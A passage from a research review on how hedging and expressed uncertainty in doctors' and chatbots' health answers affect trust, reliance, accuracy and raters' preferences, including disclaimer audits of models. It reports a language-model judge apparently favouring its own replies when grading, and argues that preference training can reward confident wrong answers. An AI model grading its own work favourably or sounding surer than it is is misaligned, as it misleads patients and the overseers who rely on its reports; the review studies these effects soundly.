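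Perhaps patients mind doubt less when the doctor is doing something to resolve it. "Let's see what happens" offers no plan, though it may be sound advice. The result for asking a nurse fits this explanation less well, unless patients thought a doctor should know more than a nurse. The patients were also predicting their reactions, which might have been different in a real consultation.

Two video studies also linked doubt to lower ratings. *The Validity of Using Analogue Patients in Practitioner–Patient Communication Research* (van Vliet, van der Wall and colleagues, 2012) summarises both. In 1988, Johnson and colleagues showed 80 people who were waiting to see a doctor one of five videos about an antibiotic prescription. The more uncertainty the doctor expressed, the less satisfied the viewers were. In 2009, Blanch and colleagues had 244 undergraduates watch videos of medical students interviewing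 people acting as patients. Students who expressed more doubt got lower scores for competence, communication and likeability. Only the 1988 study controlled how much doubt the viewers heard, so the students who hedged most in the 2009 study may really have been less competent, and the viewers may have noticed.

Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues (2022), in *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care*, reviewed 19 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had mixed effects on patients. Part of the disagreement seems to come from the method, because people who imagine being the patient often react badly to doubt. In a 2018 experiment by Bhise and colleagues, 71 parents read about a case of abdominal pain. They considered a doctor who said "not sure" less trustworthy and less competent than one who said "most likely", and were less inclined to follow the unsure doctor's advice.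 They responded better to a doctor who listed the possible diagnoses.

Studies of doctors at work have found less harm from expressing doubt. Epstein and colleagues surveyed 4,746 patients of 100 American doctors in 2007, and doctors who said "I don't know" didn't get lower ratings. But the researchers had recorded these doctors with actors playing patients, so the patients who gave the ratings may not have heard them express doubt. Gordon and colleagues studied 43 male veterans in 2000 and found higher satisfaction when doctors expressed doubt, provided they also gave information, spoke positively and treated the patient as a partner. Neither study controlled which patients heard doubt. Van Vliet and colleagues also note that real patients tend to give their doctors very high scores, which leaves little room for a difference to show.

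The effect of expressing doubt can also depend on who expresses it. In 2013, Cousin and colleagues studied 120 people who read written cases and 69 patients of Swiss general practitioners. Doubt lowered satisfaction only when a female doctor expressed it to a male patient. Results for doctors may therefore not carry over to chatbots.

### Choosing between two versions of a consultation

Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, used a design closer to the way preference data is collected. They showed 111 members of the British public two videos of the same consultation, about either a headache or a change in bowel habit, and asked which they preferred. The doctor expressed uncertainty about the diagnosis in only one of the videos. Seventy-one people (64%, 95% confidence interval 55% to 73%) preferred that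 video, and 40 preferred the other.

The uncertain version also worried people more, by 1.14 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Satisfaction, trust and perceived competence were slightly higher, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Whether it seems harmful for doctors to express uncertainty therefore depends on which outcome a study measures.

Most people who preferred the uncertain version wanted to be better informed. One said that words like "likely" made the doctor seem more honest. Others expected to look up their symptoms anyway and wanted to hear that the doctor had considered cancer. A few found the uncertain version more worrying but still preferred it. Those who chose the other video often found the extra detail in the uncertain version confusing or frightening. One was unsettled that the doctor called cancer unlikely instead of ruling it out.

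These reasons help explain why the result differs from the earlier ones. Besides hedging, the doctor in the uncertain video discussed other diagnoses and the limits of the tests, so the study provides better evidence about informative uncertainty than about a bare "I'm not sure". The parents in the 2018 experiment also responded well to a list of possible diagnoses. About three quarters of the British participants had a degree and two thirds were 50 or older, although the researchers found no link between education and preference.

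If raters chose between chatbot answers in the same way, the Bradley–Terry formula would give the uncertain version a score about 0.6 higher, and preference training would make the model express more doubt. Whether raters do this probably depends on what the uncertain answer contains.

### "I'm not sure, but..." in AI answers

The most informative experiment on AI answers measured trust, reliance and accuracy together. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that were hard to look up directly. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, based on real answers from Microsoft's Copilot, and could check them in any way they liked. A fourth group had no AI. The AI was right on four questions and wrong on four. One of the three AI groups saw answers without hedges. The other two saw hedges on half of the answers,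 worded in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

| Outcome | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Agreement with the AI's answers | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
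| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered confidence, willingness to use the AI and agreement with it, and significantly raised accuracy. The impersonal hedges had smaller effects on confidence, agreement and accuracy, none of them significant. Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from questions that the AI got wrong. Even with first-person hedges, people got fewer than half of those questions right, compared with 65% for people without the AI. (The overall advantage of having no AI reflects the design, since an AI that is wrong half the time can't help much with yes-or-no questions.)

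Kim and colleagues hedged answers at random, so hedges were unrelated to whether an answer was wrong. The hedges still helped, which is a little surprising. In the first-person group, people's accuracy was 76% on hedged answers and 74% on unhedged ones, compared with 64% among people who never saw a hedge. The first-person hedges apparently made people more careful with every answer from the system.

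The impersonal wording had a larger effect on individual answers, cutting agreement from 85% on unhedged answers to 71% on hedged ones, compared with a drop from 80% to 73% for the first-person wording. Participants who saw first-person hedges were more likely to blame the AI's own limits (21% against 7%), while those who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. Participants may have treated a weakness in the system as a reason to check everything it writes, and a hard question as a reason to check only that answer. The experiment didn't test this interpretation, but it would account for both patterns.

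Random hedges also do harm. When the AI was right, an impersonal hedge lowered people's accuracy from 95% to 83%. Hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers should avoid most of this loss, though the experiment didn't test any. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a study outside medicine, offers some evidence that placement matters. Hedged advice cut people's acceptance of wrong moves by about 21 percentage points. In a "self-hedged" condition, the advice seemed just as unsure, but people accepted wrong moves about 14 points more often than with the first kind of hedging.

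People who saw first-person hedges considered the system about as competent and honest as other participants did, and they made better decisions, but they were less willing to use it. A company that tuned its chatbot to keep users would therefore have a reason to drop the wording that helped them most. Trust and reliance can also change separately. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), risk messages about health lowered general trust more than general risk messages did, but didn't change how confident people were in deciding whether to rely on the chatbot.

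### Doubt shown as a score, a diagram or highlighted words

A single hedge at the start of an answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detail helps. They gave 192 American graduates eight medical questions and fixed answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. Each group of 48 saw one of four versions:

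- no information about uncertainty
- one uncertainty score for the whole answer, stated by the model
- a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each
- the answer with its less probable words highlighted in red.

None of the three displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% with the single score to 66% with no display. Highlighted words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and the increase occurred for both right and wrong answers. The diagram left agreement unchanged but reduced checking. People clicked on a link for 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. Both the diagram and the single score made people less sure of their final answers.

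Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge reliability without leaving the page, but they judged it no better than people who saw no diagram. Poor uncertainty estimates are probably a large part of the problem. The researchers deliberately used ordinary estimates, which are often overconfident even for wrong answers. The highlighting was based on token probabilities, which reflect doubt about phrasing as well as doubt about facts. A reader who sees red on a harmless choice of words and none on a wrong claim may well conclude that the claim is safe to believe.

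This makes the benefit in the 2024 experiment look less general. Participants in 2024 saw an explicit "I'm not sure" on half of the answers, whereas a score from an overconfident model can look reassuring. The 2026 participants were also more careful to begin with, perhaps because they all had degrees and the page had a built-in search panel. When they saw no uncertainty, they agreed with the AI on 67% of questions, compared with 81% in 2024, so there was less over-reliance to correct.

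### Trust in inaccurate answers

Raters who could recognise a wrong answer might penalise it however confident it sounded. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether laypeople can recognise wrong answers. They took 150 patients' questions with doctors' replies from an online health service and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer the same questions. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. Across three experiments, 300 people judged a selection of these answers. The table shows results from the second experiment, in which participants didn't know who had written each answer. All scores except validity are on a scale from 1 to 5.

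| Judgment | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People rated the inaccurate AI answers about the same as the doctors' answers, with no significant differences between the two. They rated inaccurate AI answers slightly lower than accurate ones, so accuracy may have had some influence, but not nearly enough to protect a patient. Their intention to follow the advice is also only a prediction of whether they would, since nobody had to act on it.

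The experiment didn't vary confidence, so it can't show that people rated the AI answers higher because they sounded confident. In one published example, the AI answer was the less confident one. A patient asks whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor's reply begins with "No", while GPT-3 writes that surgery may help but "this is not guaranteed". Clarity may explain the ratings better, since people found the AI answers significantly easier to understand. The "low accuracy" label also covers answers that the physicians mostly marked "maybe", and newer models make fewer errors. The finding still matters for preference training, because raters like these would barely reward a right answer over a clearly written wrong one.

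How a health claim is presented affects how much people believe it. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people in Poland true and false health claims. Participants found false claims, such as the claim that urine therapy works, more credible in a ChatGPT conversation than in an online article. Forum posts had a similar effect, so the cause may be the conversational format rather than trust in AI specifically.

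### Which tone laypeople prefer

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked laypeople to choose between a confident and a hedged version of the same AI health answer. The closest study is *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), in which 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, judged 15 chatbot replies about chest pain, rashes and other common problems. The researchers labelled each reply as confident or tentative and as accurate or inaccurate. The table shows the averages of their published results for each combination of labels, on scales from 1 to 7.

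| Chatbot's reply | Number of replies | "Sounds confident" | "I would follow the advice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, confident tone | 5 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Accurate, tentative tone | 5 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Inaccurate, confident tone | 3 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Inaccurate, tentative tone | 2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Accuracy strongly affected how confident the replies sounded to participants, while tone had almost no effect. People may have called a reply confident when they found it convincing, which would make such ratings a poor measure of tone. They were also more willing to follow inaccurate advice when its tone was tentative than when it was confident. One of the two inaccurate, tentative replies told someone with a headache and disturbed vision that it was "probably just eye strain or dehydration". A count of hedging words would score this reply as cautious because it includes "probably", but "just" makes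 it reassuring, and 36% of participants thought the advice was accurate.

These comparisons are weak evidence about tone, however. The replies differed in content as well as wording, everyone saw them in the same order, and no clinician checked their accuracy. Denecke and Gabarron describe the results as exploratory. Some participants wrote that words like "probably" and "maybe" reduced their confidence, but this effect doesn't appear in the average ratings.

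Outside medicine, a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues comes closer to a fair test. According to *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), people playing a word game were more satisfied with plain advice from GPT than with advice that contained hedges or expressions of certainty. Zhou and colleagues also found that raters favored plain answers. But the preference could be different for health questions, because bad advice may harm a patient far more than losing a point harms a player.

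Interviews suggest that people want to know about uncertainty, at least when asked. Everyone interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) thought it would help to know how confident a chatbot was, and most preferred percentages to labels such as "high". One wanted the number to be 100% for questions about their own health, so this person might well ask for honest percentages and then reject an answer that gave 70%. A confident tone doesn't persuade everyone. One of the 15 participants in *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) said of a chatbot, "It sounds so sure, but I don't know if it's right."

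Laypeople can also prefer a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to confidence. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed 100 adults in Bangalore pairs of chatbot conversations that reached the same correct diagnosis. One chatbot recommended treatment according to medical guidelines, while the other recommended what local patients often receive, such as antibiotics for a cold. Most participants preferred the second. With another 100 people, the researchers added a short note to the guideline advice, for example that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not colds, and preferences shifted towards that advice. Raters with similar expectations would train a model to overprescribe even if its tone never changed. The note's effect suggests that a brief reason can make unwelcome advice more acceptable, and briefly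 explaining a doubt might make the doubt more acceptable too.

### Imagined patients, short encounters and early ratings

Almost none of the people in the AI experiments were asking about their own health. Someone who has just found blood in his stools may want reassurance more than a volunteer does, or may read the answer more carefully. Van Vliet and colleagues found some support for using volunteers who imagine being patients, since breast cancer survivors and healthy women reacted similarly to videos of consultations in one study. But that study tested a doctor's compassion, and the two groups might not react similarly to doubt.

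The encounters were also short, and eight questions give people little chance to learn whether a system's hedges mean anything. If the hedges were random, people would learn to ignore them. With a well-calibrated system, they might learn to check the hedged answers and accept the rest. Kim and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment on music recommendations in which accurate signals of confidence raised trust the most without encouraging over-reliance. Patients in Ogden's study also minded a doctor's uncertainty less when they had known the doctor for longer. Experiments that lasted weeks could show whether people remain less willing to use a hedging AI after seeing that its hedged answers are wrong more often than its other answers.

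Finally, people gave their ratings before they knew whether the answer was right, as raters in preference training often do. The man with anaemia might prefer the reply that tells him to take iron, and change his mind when a later examination finds a tumour. Researchers could test for such changes by using questions with known answers and collecting ratings before and after revealing them. They would need many cases, because a single outcome can mislead. If the examination found nothing, the man might wish he had never read the word "cancer", even though the warning was good advice when he got it.

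## Studies of clinicians as raters and users

Laypeople rated inaccurate medical answers from GPT-3 about as highly as doctors' answers. Physicians should be better raters, because they can check an answer against what they know and are trained to expect that many diagnoses start out uncertain. If so, companies could reduce overconfidence in their models by hiring physicians as raters. No study seems to have tested this directly by asking physicians to choose between hedged and unhedged versions of the same answer. The available evidence comes from clinicians who compared, graded, edited or used answers that differed in more than hedging.

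### What clinicians reward when they compare answers

MedArena is a website where clinicians enter a question, see answers from two unnamed language models and pick the better one. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,571 of these choices in *MedArena*. Clinicians gave a reason for 153 of them. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. One clinician wanted something briefer, such as "cardiac causes (unlikely if asymptomatic)", which still indicates how likely the causes are.

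GPT-4o-mini sorted the reasons into five categories, none of which covered confidence or hedging, so the study can't show how much a confident tone mattered. Presentation did matter, since answers with more bold text won more often even after the analysis accounted for which models were competing. Length and citations had no clear effect. Bold text may help a busy reader find the main point, but it adds no medical content. Wu and colleagues warn that persuasive wrong answers could win too often because the site records preferences, not correctness.

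*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, from November 2025, has more detail on why clinicians prefer one model to another. Its researchers used about 8,200 treatment records from a Chinese hospital to adapt a medical model with 8 billion parameters. The model had to give a diagnosis, a treatment plan and its reasoning. They compared four methods, the last three of which started from the fine-tuned model:

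- supervised fine-tuning on the records, with reasoning text added
- DPO, with the answer from the record as the preferred one and the fine-tuned model's own answer as the rejected one
- group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each case and learns from those that match the record better than the group's average
- treatment guidelines in the prompt, without further training.

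A panel of reproductive medicine specialists then reviewed 100 cases without knowing where each answer came from. For each case, they chose among the fine-tuned model's answer, the GRPO model's answer and the treating physician's original decision.

| Method | Accuracy on three structured decisions | Named at least one right diagnosis | Specialists' first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.7% | 87% | 51.2% |
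| DPO | 76.0% | 41% | not shown to them |
| GRPO | 77.1% | 89% | 26.2% |
| Guidelines in the prompt | 75.0% | 87% | not shown to them |
| Original decision | – | – | 22.7% |

The GRPO-trained model was the most accurate, but the specialists preferred the fine-tuned model about twice as often. They rated the fine-tuned model's reasoning higher (4.17 against 4.08 out of 5) and its treatment plans as more feasible (4.21 against 4.09). The researchers attribute this to GRPO rewarding only the final decisions, so nothing in that training kept the reasoning clear.

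"Paradox" is a strong word for this result, because the two models' accuracy differed by less than half a percentage point. The specialists could hardly have noticed such a gap in 100 cases. More worryingly, they reported invented or irrelevant material more often in the fine-tuned model's answers (18.6% against 15.0%) and still preferred them, picking that model over the other about 66% of the time. In the earlier calculation, a preference of only 60% could remove most hedges.

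It is unknown whether confidence influenced the specialists' choice, because they rated accuracy, reasoning, feasibility and invented content, but not how sure an answer sounded. Clear reasoning can make an answer more convincing, but it can also reveal its weaknesses. The DPO model learned from treatment records rather than raters' choices, so the study provides no evidence about how training on clinicians' preferences affects hedging.

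### Judging whether an answer is too sure

Clinicians may be better at recognising overconfidence when researchers tell them to look for it. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) took 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's public set of health conversations for testing models, and deleted the second half of the user's last message in each. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then replied. A reply counted as appropriate if it pointed out that information was missing, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question. One reply that GPT-5.5 judged inappropriate gave a woman with mild postnatal depression a full three-month plan without mentioning that important facts might be missing.

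The same four models judged all 200 replies. Two independent clinicians judged 50 of them without knowing which model had written each one or how the models had judged it. The table compares the results for those 50 replies. It leaves out Afrasyab's own ratings, which closely matched the stricter clinician's.

| Rater | Appropriate | Too confident |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 20% |
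| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 28% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 34% |
| Stricter clinician | 52% | 48% |

A safety report on these replies could therefore give a failure rate of 16% or 48%, depending on who rated them. The two clinicians differed from each other as much as the most lenient and strictest models did. They agreed on 37 of the 50 replies, but would have agreed on about 25 if they had assigned labels at random at the same rates. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.47.

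Most of the disagreement came from one clinician being stricter. The more lenient clinician accepted 11 replies that the stricter one rejected, and rejected only 2 that the stricter one accepted. Afrasyab suggests both positions may be defensible. One clinician may want the model to ask questions before advising, while another may accept conditional advice that states what is unknown. Clinicians can also differ on how soon a patient needs to be seen, so averaging their ratings may hide a real disagreement about good care.

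The choice of judge also changed the ranking of the models. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it rated 14% of its own replies as too confident, which placed it second of the four models. The other three judges rated 30% of its replies as too confident on average, which placed it third. The figures differ partly because GPT-5.5 judged every model leniently. After adjusting for this, Afrasyab estimates that GPT-5.5 favoured its own replies by about 10 percentage points, but the sample was so small that this could be chance.

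These results are some evidence that medical training makes raters stricter. All four models were more lenient than the stricter clinician, who rejected about a quarter of the replies that all four had approved. But the more lenient clinician's standard was close to those of Gemini and Grok, so a medical degree doesn't guarantee a strict rater. The automatic deletions were also flawed, since 14 of the 33 different messages behind the 50 replies could still be answered and 7 were requests for rewriting or administrative help. These flaws probably don't explain the models' leniency, because the gap between models and clinicians was wider on clinical messages that really lacked necessary facts.

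### Citations as a signal of confidence

A citation doesn't state how sure a model is, but it can have a similar effect to "I'm certain", because it suggests that the answer rests on evidence. A doctor who sees a passage from a guideline below a recommendation may feel less need to question it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied this with 46 physicians who treat skin disease. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions in the following way:

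1. The physician chose an answer without help.
2. The physician saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook and has a language model (here Llama 4 Scout) answer from the passages it finds. The cited passages appeared with the answer.
3. The physician rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer.
4. The physician kept or changed the original choice.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues then looked at the questions that either the physician or CORA, but not both, got right at first.

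| First answers | What the physician did | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | Kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When CORA was wrong, physicians who had the right answer nearly always kept it if no citation seemed to support CORA, but about two thirds gave it up if one did. Chanda and colleagues say that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to settle the question, and that physicians did not reliably notice when that evidence was missing.

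Trusting the citations was still reasonable on average. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements where a citation seemed supportive, so physicians would have got 121 right by always switching to its answer, compared with the 101 they did get right. But the citations didn't help them recognise the 23 cases where CORA was wrong. Such errors would probably be more common outside an exam, since CORA with the same language model was right only 62% of the time on open-ended questions based on recently published case reports.

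The drop from 92% to 35% is also an association, based on 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues didn't vary the citations, and physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians whom the answer had already persuaded may have rated the citation more generously, so the citation may not have changed their minds. The researchers propose pairing right and wrong answers with supportive, merely relevant or contradictory passages, or with none. They expect confidence scores to carry a similar risk but didn't test any.

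### Hedges that clinicians add to AI drafts

Clinicians both add and remove expressions of doubt when they edit AI text. Some clinics use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note, which the clinician then corrects and signs. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared drafts with final notes in 62,811 note sections from the University of California's health system. They searched for 536 hedging terms in the passages that clinicians had reworded. In 4,803 sections, clinicians added hedging where the draft's wording had none, and in 3,135 they removed it completely. When clinicians replaced one hedging term with another, they most often changed "likely" to "possibly".

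This is evidence against a general preference among clinicians for confident text, but it is weaker than the counts suggest. The reworded passages also grew from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.5. The published totals work out at about 2.9 hedging terms per 100 words before editing and 3.0 after, so most of the increase in hedging terms may reflect longer text. The list of terms includes "if" and "or", which often express no doubt. The main comparison also leaves out sentences that clinicians deleted or added whole, so it can't show whether the finished notes were more hedged than the drafts.

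The clinicians also had reasons to hedge that a rater doesn't have. In earlier interviews that the study cites, clinicians said that phrases such as "low suspicion" could protect them legally. A clinician who signs a note is responsible for it if the diagnosis is wrong. The same clinician might prefer a plain answer when asking a chatbot about a drug dose, since nobody else will read it.

### Showing uncertainty to physicians

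Physicians may also welcome being shown a model's uncertainty. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested software that outlines diseased areas on MRI scans of the spine. The software is not a language model. Nine physicians each reviewed 30 outlines, half of them with a coloured map showing where the software was uncertain. With the map, average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and review time fell from 45 seconds to 39. Trust rose most among residents (doctors still in specialist training).

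More trust in the software is an improvement only if the software is reliable. The researchers chose the scans so that a third of the outlines were relatively poor. A useful map should have lowered trust in those and raised it in the good ones, but the study reports only the averages. The map highlighted the faulty area in four of five obvious failures. Duan and colleagues did not measure whether physicians corrected more errors with it.

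Doctors often express doubt to one another by listing possible diagnoses. Laypeople responded fairly well to such lists from doctors, but a list from a language model did not help radiologists much. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis, five diagnoses in order of likelihood, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone, while the list raised it by 2.5 points, which could be chance.

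Radiologists who saw the list also followed GPT-4's errors more often. When its top diagnosis was wrong, they gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. Radiologists shown a single diagnosis did so 25% to 31% of the time, and those shown step-by-step reasoning did so 30% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, so readers stop looking for other possibilities.

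Part of the difference probably comes from the accuracy of the advice. GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong in 35% of cases in the list format and 20% with reasoning, so the groups saw different errors. On the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, reasoning had no significant advantage. The list was also a poor display of uncertainty. It always contained five diagnoses without probabilities, so a radiologist couldn't tell from it whether the first was nearly certain or only slightly more likely than the second.

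Without a useful signal, asking physicians to be sceptical may not help either. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024) gave 20 physicians in Japan 20 patient histories, each with ten possible diagnoses from an automated system. Half of the lists lacked the right diagnosis. Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the right diagnosis was on each list. Their diagnostic accuracy was 41.5%, compared with 46% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. They thought the right diagnosis was on 87 of the 100 lists that contained it, but also on 64 of the 100 that didn't. Most of the physicians were fairly early in their careers, and they had three minutes per case.

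Showing doctors a model's uncertainty can only help if the estimate tracks accuracy. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a study in a primary care clinic, the model became more confident as conversations went on. Neither its confidence nor its entropy was associated with better diagnostic accuracy, so showing these scores to doctors would not have helped them decide which diagnoses to check.

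No trial seems to have given physicians the same language model's answers with and without an estimate of its uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues ran a similar test, showing uncertainty through scores, diagrams and highlighted words, but their participants were members of the public. Physicians might use such displays better because they know which doubts matter for treatment. They might also ignore them, which would be justified if a confidence score were often high on wrong answers.

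### Rating for training, rating for research and use at the bedside

The same physician might treat a hedge differently in each of these settings. MedArena collects overall choices, as preference training usually does, and physicians made half of them in less than a minute. Under these conditions, a well-placed expression of doubt is only one of the things that can affect the choice, along with detail, clarity and bold text, so a physician may pick the more confident answer without judging its confidence.

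Clinicians can more easily reject an answer for being too sure when researchers ask them a narrower question, as Afrasyab did. Companies could give their raters similar instructions, and OpenAI already has physicians review its models' health answers. But a company would first have to decide whether an answer should meet the stricter clinician's standard or the more lenient one's. If it left this to each rater, the reward model would learn a mixture of the two standards that depended on whom the company hired.

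Ratings may not predict well whether a physician will act on an answer. Spitzer's radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful, although their accuracy was 9.7 points higher with reasoning than with the list. Citations had no clear effect on which answers won on MedArena, but in the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians were much more likely to change their minds when a citation seemed supportive.

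Unlike physicians who rate answers for a company, physicians who treat patients can also act on a doubt. The doctor treating the man with anaemia and weight loss, for example, can order a colonoscopy.

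## Disclaimers and informative uncertainty in chatbot health answers

Patients can't order a colonoscopy, but they can still act on a doubt if they know what it is and what would settle it. A fixed disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" gives them neither. Suppose a 45-year-old man writes that he has had a sharp pain on the left side of his chest since he helped a friend move house two days ago, and that it hurts more when he presses on it. A chatbot could give him any of these answers:

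1. **Flat:** "You have strained a chest muscle. Take ibuprofen and avoid heavy lifting. It should settle within two weeks."
2. **Flat with a disclaimer:** "You have strained a chest muscle. Take ibuprofen and avoid heavy lifting. It should settle within two weeks. I am not a doctor, and this is not medical advice."
3. **Informative:** "This is most likely a strained chest muscle, because it began after lifting and hurts when you press on it. A heart problem or a clot in the lung is less likely but possible. You haven't mentioned whether the pain also comes on when you climb stairs. If it does, see a doctor today. Call an ambulance if it spreads to your arm or jaw, or if you feel faint, sweaty or short of breath."

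The flat answer and the one with a disclaimer make the same claim with the same certainty. The disclaimer describes the chatbot and would be just as true below an answer about a sprained ankle. The informative answer tells the man the most likely diagnosis, the alternatives, which missing fact he can supply, and which signs mean he should get help.

We can work out how much a warning tells him. Suppose the chatbot gets 10% of its chest pain answers wrong. After the man sees a warning, the odds that his answer is wrong are

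$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{warning})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{warning})} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{right})}$$

If 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and every answer carries a warning, an answer with a warning still has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the chatbot instead warned on 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, a wrong answer would be six times as likely as a right one to carry a warning. The chance of an error would then be 40% with a warning and about 5% without one.

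A fixed disclaimer might still make people more careful in general, as the randomly placed first-person hedges did in the 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues. But the disclaimer can't help the man decide which answers to check.

### How often chatbots give disclaimers and referrals

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) reported in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* that disclaimers had nearly disappeared from newer models' answers by 2025. They collected 500 health questions that people commonly search for online, 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, drug safety, mental health and test results. Between February and April 2025, they sent each question three times to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They counted as disclaimers only statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified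 to give medical advice, so "I suggest you consult your physician" did not count.

| Release year | Models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta | 12.4% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 2, DeepSeek V2.5, V3 and R1 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 | 0.97% |

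The yearly averages make the decline look smoother than it was. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and mostly from its answers about mental health. It gave a disclaimer in 81% of those answers, but in only 14% of its answers about emergencies and 0.3% of those about drugs. The rate for drug questions, where a wrong answer can be dangerous, was already too low to fall much. Most of the 2024 average comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave disclaimers in 57% of its answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the same year, gave them in 2.5%.

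Sharma and colleagues also showed models 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models, but the second figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a disclaimer on 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin images. The average for the four 2025 models works out at about 10%, so disclaimers on images seem to have roughly halved.

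The researchers tested the models through APIs, which other software uses to connect to them, rather than through the public websites. Products such as ChatGPT and Gemini show a notice such as "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the screen, according to *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*. Companies may therefore have moved the warning from the answer to the page around it, and an API test would show only that the warning had disappeared.

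*Curbside Chatbots* (November 2026), a newer audit of 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models, suggests that disclaimers haven't disappeared. It found a disclaimer in 11% of the answers and a recommendation to see a professional in 85%. Qwen 3.5 Plus gave a disclaimer in 91% of its answers, but there was no clear pattern by model family or generation. These rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the questions were different and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave disclaimers most often on mental health. The models also adapted their referrals to the reader, recommending a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers but in 66% when a clinician asked about the same case.

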